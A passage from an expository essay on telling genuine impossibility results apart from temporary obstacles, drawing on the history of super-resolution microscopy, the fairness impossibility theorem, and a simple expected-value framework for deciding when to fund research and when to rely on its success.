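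They also point out that early statisticians often studied a different objective, predicting new measurements at the same inputs as the training data. A model that fits its training data exactly just repeats the old measurements, so its expected squared error on that objective is twice the variance of the noise, however many parameters it has. The old advice was sound for that task, but it was a mistake to apply it to predictions for new inputs and to treat the raw number of parameters as a measure of complexity.

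### Taking a law for a temporary problem

Hell's essay also describes the opposite mistake. In 1978, the biophysicist Christoph Cremer proposed a hologram that would focus light to a single point, perhaps an infinitely sharp one. Scanning this point across a sample would have shown details far smaller than Abbe's limit. According to Hell, no hologram could produce such a point, because that would violate the laws of how light travels.

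Cremer proposed to beat the diffraction limit while keeping its premise that a microscope separates objects by focusing light. STED drops that premise and leaves the limit on focused light in place. Asking which premise each idea removes, as one would with an impossibility proof, would have distinguished the two proposals before anyone built anything.

The mistake seems to have done little harm in this case. Cremer later joked that the paper was a youthful indiscretion, and he wrote one of the letters that helped Hell get his first independent stipend. The harm can be greater when a whole field is mistaken, as when researchers looked for a distortion measure that would remove the conflict Blau and Michaeli later proved. Some of those measures may still have been useful for other reasons.

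Waiting for a solution can also lead people to put off choosing between values. Suppose a court uses a risk tool with unequal error rates and expects the next version to satisfy every definition of fairness. If the groups reoffend at different rates and prediction stays imperfect, the fairness theorem shows that no such version is possible. Meanwhile, defendants live with whatever inequality the present tool produces, although nobody has decided that it is the least bad one.

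The harm may be greatest when people deploy a system because they assume a solution will arrive. For example, a company might release an agent that sometimes guesses a patient's dose, because it expects next year's training method to make the agent safer without making it less useful. If the method never arrives, the company has to either withdraw a product that hospitals depend on or keep exposing patients to the risk of a wrong dose.

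### When to search and when to rely on success

The two mistakes call for different standards of evidence. Suppose research into removing a conflict costs 10, and removing it would be worth 100. If p is the probability that the research succeeds, its expected value is

100p − 10

which is positive when p is above 10%. Now suppose that relying on success in advance gains 100 if the solution arrives and loses 300 if it doesn't. The expected value of relying on it is

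100p − 300(1 − p) = 400p − 300

which is positive only when p is above 75%. These figures are illustrative, and real costs are much harder to estimate.

| Chance of success | Expected value of searching | Expected value of relying on success | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5 | −280 | neither |
| 40% | +30 | −140 | search, but don't rely on it |
| 90% | +80 | +60 | search and rely on it |

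When the chance of success is between 10% and 75%, it makes sense both to fund the research and to plan as though it will fail. A scientist can therefore say that a conflict may well be removable, and a regulator can refuse to assume that it will be, even if they agree completely about the evidence.

More generally, searching is worthwhile when p exceeds the cost of the research divided by the value of success. Relying on success is worthwhile when p exceeds L/(G + L), where G is the gain if the solution arrives and L is the loss if it doesn't. If the company could withdraw its agent easily and lose only 20, the threshold for relying on success would fall from 75% to 17%. If it would lose 900, the threshold would rise to 90%. The threshold for searching can be the higher of the two when the research is very expensive and the decision to rely on success is easy to reverse.

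The decision to search for a solution also depends on how likely this particular project is to find one if the conflict is contingent. Suppose, as in the previous section, that there is a 50% chance that two objectives are compatible and, if they are, a 30% chance that a good attempt succeeds. The first attempt then has a 15% chance of success, so it is worth a cost of 10. If it fails, an independent second attempt has a 12.4% chance and is still worthwhile. After two failures, a third attempt has a 9.9% chance, just below the threshold, so the search should stop unless somebody has a new reason to expect success.

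A new tool can provide such a reason. In 1995, the physicist Eric Betzig published another way around Abbe's limit, but it required neighbouring molecules to differ in some property, such as colour. Suitable molecules were scarce, and he left academic research. Ten years later, he came across fluorescent proteins that scientists could switch on. By switching on a few at a time, he could locate each one and combine the results into one detailed image. He demonstrated the method in 2006 and shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hell and W. E. Moerner.

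Someone relying on a solution also needs it to arrive in time. In 1994, a funder could have paid for a small test of STED, which would have cost little compared with the value of success to biology. But a biologist who had planned a three-year project around the new microscope would have had nothing to use, because the first images came in 2000 and the first commercial STED microscope wasn't finished until 2006.
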